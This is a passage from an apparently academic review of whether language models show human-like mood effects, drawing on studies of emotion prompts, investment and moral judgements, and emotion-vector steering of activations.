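Step 3 of the argument requires only that a passage tell the model something about its narrator's mood. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (Onysk and Huys, 2025) shows how much a text can reveal. In the study, 704 people answered eight open questions about symptoms of depression and then completed standard questionnaires. Several language models predicted the questionnaire answers from the written ones. The best model, Gemma 2 9B, had no special training for this, yet its predicted total scores correlated with the real ones at 0.87. It also predicted scores for anxiety (0.75), which the open questions were not designed to measure.

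These people had just described their symptoms, so Onysk and Huys treat the results as a likely upper limit for less direct text. When people wrote freely about their feelings, Kleinberg's word counts predicted mood much less accurately, explaining at most 31% of the variation in reported happiness and 26% in reported sadness.

Onysk and Huys also trained a small network to predict people's symptom scores from Gemma's activations. Its predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.6 or higher for most symptoms. Pushing the activations in the directions the network had found changed most of the questionnaire answers that Gemma gave on the writer's behalf. So a model reading a depressed person's text can carry usable information about the depression, as narrator inference requires. The test covered only answers about symptoms, so it doesn't show whether the same information would affect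 how the model interprets an unrelated event.

Their second study tested the reverse effect, that of text on people. The researchers combined answers from the first study into fictional diaries with a low or high mood. Participants (553 in the final sample) listened to the entries, retyped them from memory and wrote a continuation of about 100 words. Before and after this, they studied a list of 18 words and recalled as many as they could. The low-mood diaries reduced people's happiness compared with the high-mood ones and shifted their recall towards negative words. They also slightly raised people's ratings of how depressed they had been over the previous two weeks (*p* = 0.048), although an experiment of under half an hour could not have changed how depressed they had actually been. Controlling for how far participants said they had answered to please the researcher did not change these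 results.

This closely resembles putting a sad passage in a model's prompt, and it is hard to interpret for the same reason. The recall list included "hopeless", "miserable" and "exhausted", words that writing a depressed person's diary would bring to participants' minds whatever their mood. Either lowered mood or word association may therefore explain the shift in recall. Onysk and Huys report larger changes in mood and symptom ratings among some participants whose continuations stayed closer to the diaries, but the corresponding result for recall was not significant.

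### Judgements about something unrelated

The best evidence from everyday writing comes from hotel reviews. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* (2022) combined 12 years of bookings and reviews with weather records for guests' homes and hotels. Reviews written on rainy days after the stay had less positive text and ratings 0.1 points lower, which is 59% of the average gap between four-star and five-star hotels in the data. Rain after the stay could not have made the stay worse, so this looks like mood affecting an unrelated judgement.

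But the researchers inferred reviewers' moods from the weather. People also wrote 6.5% more reviews on rainy days, so some of the difference may come from guests who would not otherwise have written one. And guests were rating something they knew well, whereas step 1 concerns events whose meaning is unclear.

Another difficulty is that a model can learn the pairing only if the text gives some sign of the mood. A hotel guest who writes a slightly harsher review because it is raining at home will seldom mention the rain, so a model trained on the review cannot link the harshness to the mood. Writers also hide low moods. Tuck and colleagues cite evidence that people with depressive symptoms are more likely to post positive material on social media to make a good impression. For both reasons, the pairing could be weaker in text than in people.

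Fiction may pair low mood with negative readings more strongly than real diaries do, because its scenes often follow a folk theory of emotion. For example, a novelist may establish that a character is grieving and then have her hear an insult in a neutral remark, so the mood and the interpretation appear on the same page. Studies of depressed writers cannot measure how strong this pairing is in fiction.

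Laboratory studies using ambiguous words and invented stories suggest that sad people do have the tendency described in step 1. It is much less certain that their writing shows this tendency often enough for a model to learn it. Even if it doesn't, the corpus explanation could still be right, because a model that has learned to pair sad narrators with negative words may extend the pattern to interpretations it has rarely seen. That version is harder to test, because the frequency of negative interpretations in sad people's writing would no longer predict the size of the model's effect.

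### Counting the pairing in a training corpus

Developers often keep their training text private, but some large corpora are open. *Dolma* (2024) describes one with three trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic material. Researchers can search it with infini-gram, an engine introduced in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). The engine stores the position of every token in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other in the list, so the engine can count them by finding the first and last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

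According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, the engine can also count combinations of phrases, using OR to join alternatives and AND to require several groups. Neighbouring groups must fall within a set distance of each other, which is 100 tokens by default and at most 1,000.

A first attempt at the count could use unanswered messages. One group of phrases would suggest a low mood with another cause ("since the funeral", "since I lost my job"), and a second would identify the event ("never texted back", "didn't reply to my message"). A third would contain negative interpretations, such as "she hates me" or "he's ignoring me". The researcher would then repeat the search with harmless interpretations in the third group, such as "probably busy" or "must have fallen asleep". If the two searches return *N*₋ and *N*₊ matches, the estimated rate of negative interpretations is

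*N*₋ / (*N*₋ + *N*₊),

and the researcher would compare it with the rate for phrases that suggest an ordinary or happy mood.

Such a count would be crude because it would include "I don't think she hates me", could attribute one character's grief to another, and would miss every interpretation expressed in other words. When a group has more than 50,000 matches, the engine by default estimates the total from a random subset of documents, and it can wrongly return zero for a combination of common words.

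A better use of the search would be to find candidate passages for people to read. One set of readers could judge the narrator's mood and its cause. Another set could judge the narrator's interpretation with the mood-revealing sentences removed, so that neither judgement influenced the other. About 20 passages per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the toy corpus's 70% against 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. A gap of 35% against 30% would need about 1,400 per group, and the small correlations in the studies of real writers make a modest gap more likely.

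Automatic labelling would allow larger samples. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (Klinger, 2026) offers open models that tag the emotion in a text, who feels it and how that person evaluates the event. The main model processes more than a thousand texts a second on one consumer graphics card, and Klinger has applied it to 1.76 million paragraphs from English novels. However, its accuracy is limited. On 300 hand-labelled texts, it scored 0.35 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each emotion equally.

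Labelling errors would make the pairing look weaker than it is. If half the narrators tagged as sad in the toy corpus were not sad, the group's rate of perceived snubs would fall from 70% to 50%. A large language model might label more accurately, but if it associates sadness with gloom, it may label a sad narrator's neutral passage as gloomy.

Another tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), takes a response from one of the open OLMo models and finds long, distinctive stretches of it that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. If the model gave a bleak interpretation, a researcher could check whether it had reproduced a stock phrase, or whether the test scenario was in the training data.

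OLMoTrace cannot measure the rate needed for step 1, because it finds passages that match the model's answer and leaves out those in which a sad narrator took the same event well. It also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code made OLMoTrace ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens. Paraphrasing should cause a similar problem in prose. OLMoTrace's developers also warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

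Nobody appears to have published a count of how often low mood is paired with negative readings in any open corpus, although the text and search tools are freely available. There are therefore no measured figures to compare with the 70% and 30% in the toy corpus. A count could provide them, but showing that a model's behaviour depends on passages that pair the two would require training models on altered text.

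## Moral and investment judgements under irrelevant emotion

Researchers can compare a model's judgements with people's even without a count from a training corpus. If fiction and folk theory exaggerate the effects of emotion, a model that learned from them may react more strongly than people. Two experiments from 2026 allow this comparison, one on moral judgement and the other on investment.

### Adding an emotion to a moral question

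Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took short descriptions of everyday conduct and added an emotion to each. In one, the narrator buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. The positive version opens with "Feeling joy" and the negative one with "Feeling remorse". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the emotions from a list of six positive and six negative ones and inserted them using whichever of four templates sounded most natural, such as "Feeling joy", "Out of joy" or an adverb like "proudly". Its instructions were not to explain why the narrator felt that way.

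Seven models rated each version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The main test used 4,678 situations on which opinion is divided, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A second test used 1,008 claims from the ETHICS benchmark about what the narrator deserves. These come in groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to take the narrator to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because his brother has died.

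In each group, Saim and Jiang subtracted the average rating of the unreasonable claims from that of the reasonable ones. They counted a flip when adding an emotion changed the sign of this difference. For example, if a negative emotion moved the reasonable average from 5.5 to 4.0 and the unreasonable average from 3.0 to 4.5, the difference would go from +2.5 to −0.5. The table gives the average shifts for the Reddit situations and the flip rates for the ETHICS groups.

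| Model | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Flips (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

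Positive emotions raised ratings in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered them in five. The experiment did not test an unemotional addition such as "On a Tuesday", so some of the flips may come from the change in wording alone, as much of the extra bias did in the study by Coda-Forno and colleagues. But wording alone would not explain why positive and negative emotions usually had opposite effects.

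The weaker effect in more capable models is hard to reconcile with the simplest corpus explanation. If the training text pairs any mention of a bad feeling with harsh verdicts, a better predictor should reproduce that pairing more accurately, so the effect should not fade. But a better predictor should also be better at recognising that the feelings belong to the narrator and not to whoever is giving the rating. Post-training may also have helped models make this distinction. Another possible explanation is that the newer models have seen the accepted answers, because both datasets have been public since 2020.

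### The narrator's feelings are relevant

The emotions are more relevant to the judgements than they appear. Saim and Jiang draw on the theory that people use their own feelings as information, but in their experiment the feelings belong to the person being judged. Those feelings can also change the nature of what that person did. A parent who cuts off a daughter's internet access "out of anger" has a different motive from one who does it "out of love", and most moral views treat motives as relevant.

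The ratings for remorse show that the models took into account what an emotion implies about the narrator. Remorse, a negative emotion, tended to raise ratings, while relief often lowered them. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse signals that the narrator admits a wrong, and that relief implies the narrator had expected trouble. When they left out both emotions, the average shift for negative emotions in Qwen-3-30B went from +0.15 to −0.38.

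If negative words had made later words more negative, or had put the model into a bad mood, remorse should have lowered ratings as anger and disgust did. The models instead seem to have followed the common belief that people who are sorry deserve some forgiveness. They could have learned this from typical continuations or through narrator inference. Saim and Jiang also point to training text, arguing that emotion influences how people write about right and wrong and that models learn the resulting associations.

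For comparison, four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four showed the pattern found in most of the models, with higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ratings for negative ones. Another rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals. Remorse, however, raised the ratings of all four people, as it did for the models.

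Saim and Jiang conclude that people's judgements do not shift systematically as the models' do. Four raters are too few to establish that, especially when they disagree so much. The claim that models overreact fits only some of the models. With positive emotions, the human average rose by 0.20 and GPT-5.1's rose by 0.12.

The rating prompt may have enlarged the models' shifts, because it showed all three versions together and told the model to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". Following that instruction could lead a model to give three different numbers. Showing each version in a separate conversation would remove this influence. Even then, the experiment would mainly test how a model judges an emotional person, whereas mood congruence concerns how a judge's own mood affects their judgements of other things.

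### Choosing between a stock and a bond

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) came closer to testing an incidental mood. Eight GPT models made investment choices in blocks of six rounds. In each round, the model first had to describe the past events or memories that an image brought to mind. It then chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The instructions stated that the images had no connection to the investment.

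At the start of each block, a computer picked a good or a bad stock with equal probability. A good stock paid $10 in 75% of rounds and a bad one in 25%. After each choice the model learned what the stock had paid, and then estimated the probability that the stock was good. The correct answer after *n* rounds with *k* gains is

*P*(good) = 1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ).

Two gains in two rounds, for example, give a probability of 1/(1 + 1/9), or 90%, that the stock is good. If this probability is *p*, the stock's expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars. This exceeds the bond's $3 only when *p* is above 80%, so a model maximising its expected earnings would buy the stock only after fairly strong evidence.

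Ten volunteers rated how positive or negative each of 691 images was, and Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by average rating. Each step up the groups raised the probability of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The headline figure of 16.8 points is this effect multiplied by ten, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, which gives about 15. In the raw data, the models chose the stock a little under 40% of the time after the most negative images and about 52% of the time after the most positive ones.

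The same images changed the models' stated probabilities by only 0.03 points per step, which was not statistically significant. On this evidence, cheerful pictures increased the models' willingness to buy the stock without raising their estimates of its quality.

The order of the questions explains part of this split. In the main experiment, the model estimated the probability only after making its choice and seeing the latest payout. When Zheng asked for the estimate straight after the image, it rose by 0.38 points per step, or 3.8 points on the scale where the effect on choices was 16.8. The effect was small but statistically clear, so the images could influence stated beliefs too.

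The models also bought the stock much more often than their own probability estimates justified, even in a version with no images. Emotion is therefore not needed to explain the overall gap between belief and choice, and only the part of the gap that varies with the images resembles mood congruence.

### The retrieval account

Zheng argues that an image prompts the model to recall related material, which affects how it turns a belief into a choice. In one round, a picture of a joyful man with a pile of money led a model to recall Apple's strong share price, and it then chose the stock. In slides on the work, Zheng states that "LLMs do not have emotions" and offers memory as the alternative explanation. Zheng therefore assumed that the models had no emotions, and the experiment did not test this.

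One test of the account compared different responses to the same image. When a model's written memory was more positive, the model was more likely to choose the stock, by about 4 percentage points for each unit on a sentiment scale. The relation was clear for positive images but not statistically significant for negative ones. This suggests that the written memory matters to the choice as well as the picture.

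But the written memory is also the model's own first-person text. Describing the joy of winning a championship makes a cheerful narrator more likely, so narrator inference predicts the same result. So does a functional mood, which could make both the memory happier and the choice bolder. Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by replacing the model's memory with one written in response to a different image. If the choice followed the new memory, that would show that the text influences the choice. If it still followed the original image, something not contained in the text would have to be influencing it.

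In a second test, Zheng fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o mini on invented financial news that was either all positive or all negative. The positive copy chose the stock 59% of the time and the negative copy 34%. A copy trained on positive restaurant reviews chose it 51% of the time, and one trained on negative reviews 42%. In a separate test of self-described risk attitude, 92 of 100 answers from the copy trained on positive reviews described it as risk-loving, compared with 23 from the copy trained on negative reviews.

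The larger effect of financial news fits retrieval, since company news is more closely associated with buying stocks than restaurant reviews are. However, each pair of copies also saw its own kind of text before choosing, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the prompt. The effect of the reviews is harder for retrieval to explain, because the associations would have to cover almost anything good or bad. Associations that broad are hard to distinguish from a general cheerfulness or gloom, which could belong to a narrator the model has learned to imitate or could be a functional mood.

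The results by image topic are similarly mixed. Each step up the ten groups added 2.2 points for pictures of financial markets, 1.9 for sport and 3.1 for terrorism and rescues. If the effect came from associations with investing, it would most naturally be largest for financial pictures. But the terrorism estimate is based on only 332 choices and does not differ clearly from the financial one.

As in the moral experiment, newer models were less affected. The increase per step was about 2.4 points for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and 0.3 for the GPT-5 family. The effect was also larger when a model reported low confidence in its estimates. Zheng concludes that more capable or more confident models base their choices more firmly on what they believe. According to Eich and colleagues, mood also influences people most when they have to construct an answer, so the confidence result does not favour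 retrieval over a mood as the explanation.

### People show the split too

Zheng adapted the task from Kuhnen and Knutson's *The Influence of Affect on Beliefs, Preferences, and Financial Decisions* (2011), which tested 28 people. Participants saw pictures such as erotic scenes, rotten food or a book on the floor, then had four seconds to choose an investment. They chose the stock in 36% of rounds after negative pictures, 41% after neutral ones and 40% after positive ones. The pictures had no significant effect on their probability estimates.

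An earlier experiment supports the idea that feelings can change choices without changing beliefs. Knutson, Wimmer and colleagues (2008) found in *Nucleus accumbens activation mediates the influence of reward cues on financial risk* that erotic pictures made 15 heterosexual men take more financial risks. Activity in a brain region involved in anticipating rewards accounted for part of the effect. Kuhnen and Knutson point out that the men already knew the odds, so the pictures could not have worked by changing their beliefs about the odds.

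Both explanations would therefore predict a split between belief and choice. If a model only follows associations, an image may affect a loosely constrained choice more than a probability it can calculate. If it has a functional mood, the mood may affect its willingness to take risks, as moods seem to do in people. The split is about equally likely under both explanations, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence that the model has a mood. The model may also have recognised the experiment, because Zheng's instructions follow Kuhnen and Knutson's published instructions almost word for word, and it may have read both the task and its result.

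It is also unclear whether Zheng's models overreacted. The 16.8-point figure is the difference between the extremes of a ten-step scale, while the human study compared three kinds of picture. In an analysis modelled on the human study, the models were about 5 points more likely to choose the stock after positive images than after neutral ones, and about 6 points less likely after negative images. People were 2 points less likely to choose it after positive pictures, which was not statistically significant, and 9 points less likely after negative ones. The gap between positive and negative was about 11 points in the models and 7 in people, but negative pictures alone had a larger effect on people. Neither difference between models and people is reliable, because the standard error on that human estimate is about 4 points.

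### What overshooting would show

The small models in Saim and Jiang's experiment are a more likely case of overshooting, where emotion affects a model more than it affects people. In gambling tasks, too, describing an emotion in a prompt can affect models more than feeling it affects people. Such results suggest that a model has learned how emotions work from written accounts that exaggerate their effects. Novelists have reason to make a character's anger change a decision, but much of the anger in ordinary life changes nothing and is never written down.

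Suppose sadness makes real people 4 percentage points more likely to interpret a remark as an insult, but makes fictional characters 30 points more likely to do so. A model that shows a 30-point effect has probably learned it from fiction. The model might have learned to predict sad characters without having a mood of its own, or training might have given it a functional mood as strong as the moods in fiction. In either case, the effect would be larger than in people by the same amount, so this difference is evidence about where the size of the effect came from, but much weaker evidence about the mechanism behind it.

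The definition of a functional mood does not require its effects to have the same strength as those of a human mood. People also vary in how much their moods affect them, and someone whose bad moods distort every judgement still has moods. The size of the effect also depends on how strongly the mood is induced, and nobody knows which value of *β* in a steering experiment, or which sentence in a prompt, corresponds to a person's reaction to a sad film.

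A mismatch in the form of the effect would be more informative than a mismatch in its size. If a model's judgements changed only when an emotion word appeared in the same sentence, or changed just as much when the emotion belonged to a stranger, we would have little reason to say the model had a mood. Remorse is a modest example of a mismatch in form, because the models' ratings depended on what the word implies about the narrator, not on its valence.

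Overshooting does count against the claim that a model works as people do, and against using it as a substitute for human participants. Researchers could also test the folk theory by measuring how much an emotion changes people's judgements and asking other people to predict the change. If a model's shift matched the predictions where those predictions were wrong, the model would be following what people believe about emotion. Neither experiment collected such predictions.

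## Describing fear in the prompt versus changing the model's activations

Most people would guess that fear makes a gambler cautious, so a model that avoids bets when told to feel afraid could be reproducing either the real effect or the common belief about it. Other effects of emotion on people are less obvious, and for those the two may differ. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) included one of these effects in a large set of decision tasks, and compared emotion described in the prompt with emotion added by steering the model's activations.

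### Two ways to add an emotion

Both methods follow Banayeeanzade and colleagues. The prompts told the model to pretend to be a human feeling a certain emotion and included example statements. For fear, these statements were about not feeling safe, wanting to hide and expecting the worst. Words such as "highly" set the intensity.

To steer the model, the researchers added a direction learned from labelled Reddit comments to its activations at two layers while it was writing. The steering strength, *β*, was 35 in most tests.

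Tak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as their main model. They turned its reasoning mode on, so it wrote out its thinking before answering, because models made more consistent choices in this mode. For example, they were less likely to prefer A to B and B to C but C to A. With reasoning off, several models' choices barely depended on how much a gamble paid, which would make any effect of emotion hard to interpret.

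### A gamble worth $22

In the main task, the model chooses between a certain sum *S* and a gamble that pays *G* with probability *p*. Suppose it can have $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55. The gamble's expected value is 0.4 × $55 = $22, so the difference is

Δ*EV* = *pG* − *S* = $22 − $20 = $2,

and a model that maximises its expected winnings should gamble. If the prize were $45, the expected value would be $18 and the model should take the $20. Tak and colleagues varied the certain sum from $10 to $100 and the odds from 30% to 70%, and kept the gamble's expected value within 15% of the certain sum. They then fitted the curve

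*P*(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*τ*Δ*EV* + *b*)),

where *τ* measures sensitivity to the payoffs and *b* a general inclination to gamble.

With no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B followed the expected-value rule closely, switching from the certain sum to the gamble at around Δ*EV* = 0. Prompting fear almost eliminated gambling, however good the odds, and milder wording made little difference. Prompting anger made the model gamble more, even when the gamble was the worse option. Steering the model's activations toward fear reduced gambling gradually, and the model still gambled more as the payoff improved. In human studies, too, fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger tends to increase it, although the effects vary between tasks.

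Tak and colleagues also estimated how much the model valued larger sums, using the formula *u*(*x*) = *x*^*ρ*. When *ρ* is 1, $40 is worth twice as much as $20, and when *ρ* is lower, it is worth less than twice as much. As they increased *β* for fear, *ρ* fell smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8. At 0.95, the 40% chance of $55 is worth 18.0 units and the certain $20 is worth 17.2, so the gamble is still better. At 0.8, the gamble is worth 9.9 and the certain sum 11.0, so the prize would have to rise to about $63 before the gamble became better.

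The results for losses were similar. The researchers offered the model coin-flip bets with possible gains and losses of $5 to $14. Without an induced emotion, the model weighed gains and losses about equally, whereas people usually give losses more weight. Under strong steering towards fear, it gave losses about 1.5 times the weight of gains, so it would risk losing $10 only if it could win about $15 or more. When the prompt described medium-strength fear, the model rejected every bet.

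Part of this contrast may come from how finely each method can be adjusted. An experimenter can set *β* to any number, although very large values made the model less responsive to payoffs. There may be no wording that makes a model pretend to be only slightly afraid. Still, prompts can have graded effects. The images included in the prompts of Zheng's investment experiment changed the models' choices gradually. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional prefixes usually changed accuracy on benchmark questions only slightly. Those questions have correct answers, whereas choices about gambles depend on preference. The extreme results may therefore depend on combining an instruction to pretend with a question that has no correct answer.

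### Sadness and the unknown urn

Baillon, Koellinger and Treffers reported in 2016 that sadness reduces ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. For example, one urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, another holds 50 balls in an unknown mixture, and each pays $30 if a red ball is drawn. People often prefer the known urn, although nothing suggests that the unknown one is worse. Most people who think of sad people as pessimistic would not expect sadness to weaken this preference, since a pessimist should suspect that the unknown urn contains few red balls.

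Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the known urn even when no emotion was induced. Sadness weakens this preference in people. Steered sadness also weakened it in the model, most when the prize was large, but prompted sadness made it slightly stronger. This is the most telling difference between the two methods, because a model that had only learned that sad people are pessimistic should have shifted in the same direction under both.

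The result has a serious weakness, however. A model with no ambiguity aversion chooses each urn half the time, and so does a model that is answering at random. Suppose a model chooses the known urn 95% of the time, and steering disrupts it so much that it answers one question in five at random. It will then choose the known urn in

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

of trials, which would look like a human effect of sadness. The study contains a real example of this problem. One version of another model, Olmo3-7B, seemed to have no ambiguity aversion, but was mostly following the order in which the options appeared.

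Noise is less likely to explain the results for fear than those for sadness. Random answers would make a model accept more bad gambles as well as fewer good ones, whereas steered fear made it more cautious overall. For sadness, the researchers don't report whether vectors with no emotional meaning also weaken the preference for the known urn. The reasoning version of Olmo3-7B showed the same reduction as Qwen3-4B, but the larger Qwen3-8B gave erratic results. No one asked people to predict how sadness affects this choice, so the claim that the folk theory gets it wrong is only an assumption.

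### Where the models departed from people

In several other tasks, neither method reproduced the human pattern. For example, people rely more on stereotypes when angry and less when sad. Tak and colleagues tested this with cases in which the evidence was balanced but one detail was prejudicial. In one case, a student accused of altering an exam was on academic probation. Neither emotion had a reliable effect on the model's verdicts under either method. Tak and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning made the model consider the evidence carefully whatever the emotion, or that safety training had reduced its reliance on stereotypes.

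On welfare, sad people recommend more help for someone in financial difficulty and angry people recommend less. Prompting had no consistent effect on the model's recommendations, but steering it toward either emotion made it recommend more help. The researchers suspect that their anger vector mixes personal anger with moral outrage on behalf of people in need.

The most detailed contrary result concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Qwen3-4B showed the reverse, as it would sell items such as a plain mug for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 to buy them. In people, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, while disgust lowers both.

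| Condition | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Prompted sadness | $4.45 | $7.44 |
| Steered sadness | $5.21 | $9.95 |
| Prompted disgust | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Steered disgust | $4.12 | $10.14 |

For sadness, each method reproduced half of the human pattern. For disgust, prompting reproduced all of it, but steering raised buying prices, which disgust lowers in people. Steering raised the buying price by a little over $2 with both emotions, much as it increased welfare with both sadness and anger. These increases may be a general side effect of steering that has little to do with any particular emotion. Tak and colleagues give the price results less weight because the model did not show the endowment effect at baseline.

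Both methods did better in some tasks. Sadness made reasoning models give away more money, and disgust made them condemn wrongdoing more strongly. Across all tasks, prompting moved Qwen3-4B further in the human direction than steering did, although a model that refuses every gamble counts as strongly human-like by this measure. Steering's effects were smaller and varied more between tasks and models. The main evidence that steering is the more human-like method is therefore the form of a few effects, especially those of fear on gambling.

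### Theorising about fear and simulating it

Tak and colleagues relate prompting and steering to a debate about how people understand each other. Theory-theory holds that we predict what a frightened person will do by applying a folk theory of how fear works. Simulation theory holds that we imagine being in that person's situation and see what we would decide. Tak and colleagues suggest that prompting makes a model apply a theory of emotion, whereas steering is more like simulation because it changes an internal state that then affects the decision.

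The model's written reasoning supports the first half of this. When a version of Qwen prompted with fear was offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, it wrote that it had been asked to pretend and that "Fear makes people want security", then chose the $100. When prompted with anger, it wrote that it was indifferent between receiving $20 and $30 because an angry person would no longer care.

In a moral question, one option would certainly save one life. The other had a 25% chance of saving five and a 75% chance of saving three, so even its worst result was better. When the prompt described fear, Qwen3-4B calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose the first, reasoning that a frightened person would prefer certainty. It also wrote, "The user might be testing if the fear affects the moral judgment". The model was complying with what looked like an experiment, and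 this led it to a choice that hardly any frightened person would make.

The evidence for simulation is weaker. A model steered strongly towards fear wrote that it was shaking, denied it, lost track of the question and repeated itself at length before choosing the $100. Fear seems to affect the reasoning instead of being its subject, but the reasoning is also confused. A frightened narrator would produce much of the same text, and the steering vector may just have made such a narrator more likely. Steering may therefore be closer to role play than the contrast with prompting suggests.

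A further experiment gives better evidence about the mechanism. The researchers steered Qwen3-4B only while it was reasoning and stopped before it answered. In several tasks, this affected its choices in broadly the same way as steering it throughout. Steering therefore does not have to act on the final answer directly. It may work through the words of the reasoning, which remain in the model's input much as a frightened person's notes would if they were included in the prompt. Copying the reasoning into an unsteered model and asking for an answer would test this. If the choices were the same, the text alone would be enough to explain them.

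### Structure beyond the folk theory

A human-like result from steering would not refute the corpus explanation, because the model learned its internal representations from text and the researchers used labelled Reddit comments to find the directions. If steered sadness reduces ambiguity aversion, the effect most likely still comes from the training corpus. The result would show that the model had learned more about sadness than the folk theory contains.

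Text could supply this extra information because it records what people do as well as what they believe about emotions. Someone might write about a divorce and then mention taking a job with an unpredictable income. Thousands of posts like this could show how sadness affects choices under ambiguity, even if none of the writers had noticed the connection. A model that reasons explicitly about sadness would tend to use what people believe about its effects, while steering might bring out the pattern in what they do. This is speculative, because nobody has shown that ordinary writing contains such a pattern.

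The finding itself could also have been in Qwen3's training data, since the study of sadness and ambiguity was published years before the model. But a published finding should be easiest to use when the model is reasoning explicitly about how sad people behave, and in that condition its answers moved in the opposite direction from the finding. The match between the steered model and the study could also be a coincidence. A vector that separates sad comments from neutral ones will also capture other differences between them, such as resignation, and steering the model toward resignation might weaken any preference, including one for known odds.

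A functional mood would also fit the steering results, since the added state changed the model's own choices. But because the researchers added that state themselves, their experiment shows that it can influence the model's decisions, not whether the model enters it without steering. Later work on emotion vectors in Claude addresses that question. A useful test would be to give a model a sad passage while steering it away from sadness. If the passage then no longer affected unrelated judgements, the steering direction would probably be part of how the passage normally affects them.

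### Emotion vectors and random vectors

Other steering studies only partly agree. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 23 small models on games about cooperation, trust and bargaining. They built vectors for six emotions from crowd-written descriptions of events and compared them with random vectors, which Tak and colleagues did not do.

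They measured drift, the average size of the change in a model's decisions as a share of the possible range. If a model that can give up to $10 gives $6 instead of $4, the drift is 0.2. They also measured aligned drift, which counts a change as positive if it goes in the direction found in research on people, negative if it goes the other way, and zero if that research predicts no direction.

For Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning, the average drift was 0.239 with emotion vectors and 0.245 with random ones, so emotion vectors changed its decisions no more overall than random ones did. Aligned drift was 0.014 with emotion vectors and 0.003 with random ones, so the emotional content had at most a small effect in the human direction. Without step-by-step reasoning, average drift fell to 0.158 with emotion vectors and 0.162 with random ones. These figures suggest that reasoning makes Qwen3-4B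 more sensitive to disturbance of any kind, whereas both studies conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to emotion.

Models matched people most closely in a game where they had to accept or reject a share of some money, and rejecting it left both sides with nothing. Aligned drift reached 0.34 in one model. Tak and colleagues also found human-like effects in this game and suggest that models may have learned them from the many published accounts of it. But several models moved slightly against the human pattern in a bidding game where players can keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already spent.

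Lin and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of fear. They tested whether steering changed the emotion that a model reported, and steering any single layer towards fear failed at strengths up to 10. The games used strengths of 1.5 or less. In the games they steered a third of the layers at once, which should have a larger effect, but they did not report the same test for that setting. Their results are therefore a strong reason to require random-vector controls, but weaker evidence that steered fear has no effect of its own.

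*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) found a large effect that did survive such a control. Zhou derived a fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes, excluding pictures of disasters and damaged buildings, and added it to the activations of a model that judges whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. Without steering, the model identified 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms. With fear added, it identified 28 of the 37, but also labelled as unsafe 10 of the 28 buildings that were not in the unsafe category. With fear subtracted, it labelled no buildings unsafe. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a significant effect.

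Zhou separated the model's ability to tell the buildings apart from its willingness to call one unsafe. If *H* is the share of unsafe buildings it identifies, *F* is the share of other buildings it wrongly condemns, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the two measures are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means that the model is better at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones, and a lower *c* means that it needs less evidence to call a building unsafe. Fear lowered *c* from 1.35 to −0.16 and *d*′ from 1.52 to 1.03. The model became much more likely to call a building unsafe and worse at telling which buildings were, which is close to what mood congruence would look like in this task.

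Almost all of the effect arose while the model was describing the photographs. When Zhou kept those descriptions fixed and steered only the later reasoning, the share of unsafe buildings the model identified rose by less than 3 percentage points. Simple word association with the emotional material probably doesn't explain the effect, because the direction came from pictures with no damaged buildings. But fear and danger are closely related, and a direction that partly represents "something here is dangerous" would make a model judge buildings unsafe even if it had nothing like a mood. Sadness is negative without implying danger, so it would have been a useful comparison, but Zhou found no strength at which steering towards sadness left the model working properly.

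## Discounting: does the effect shrink when the mood is explained away?

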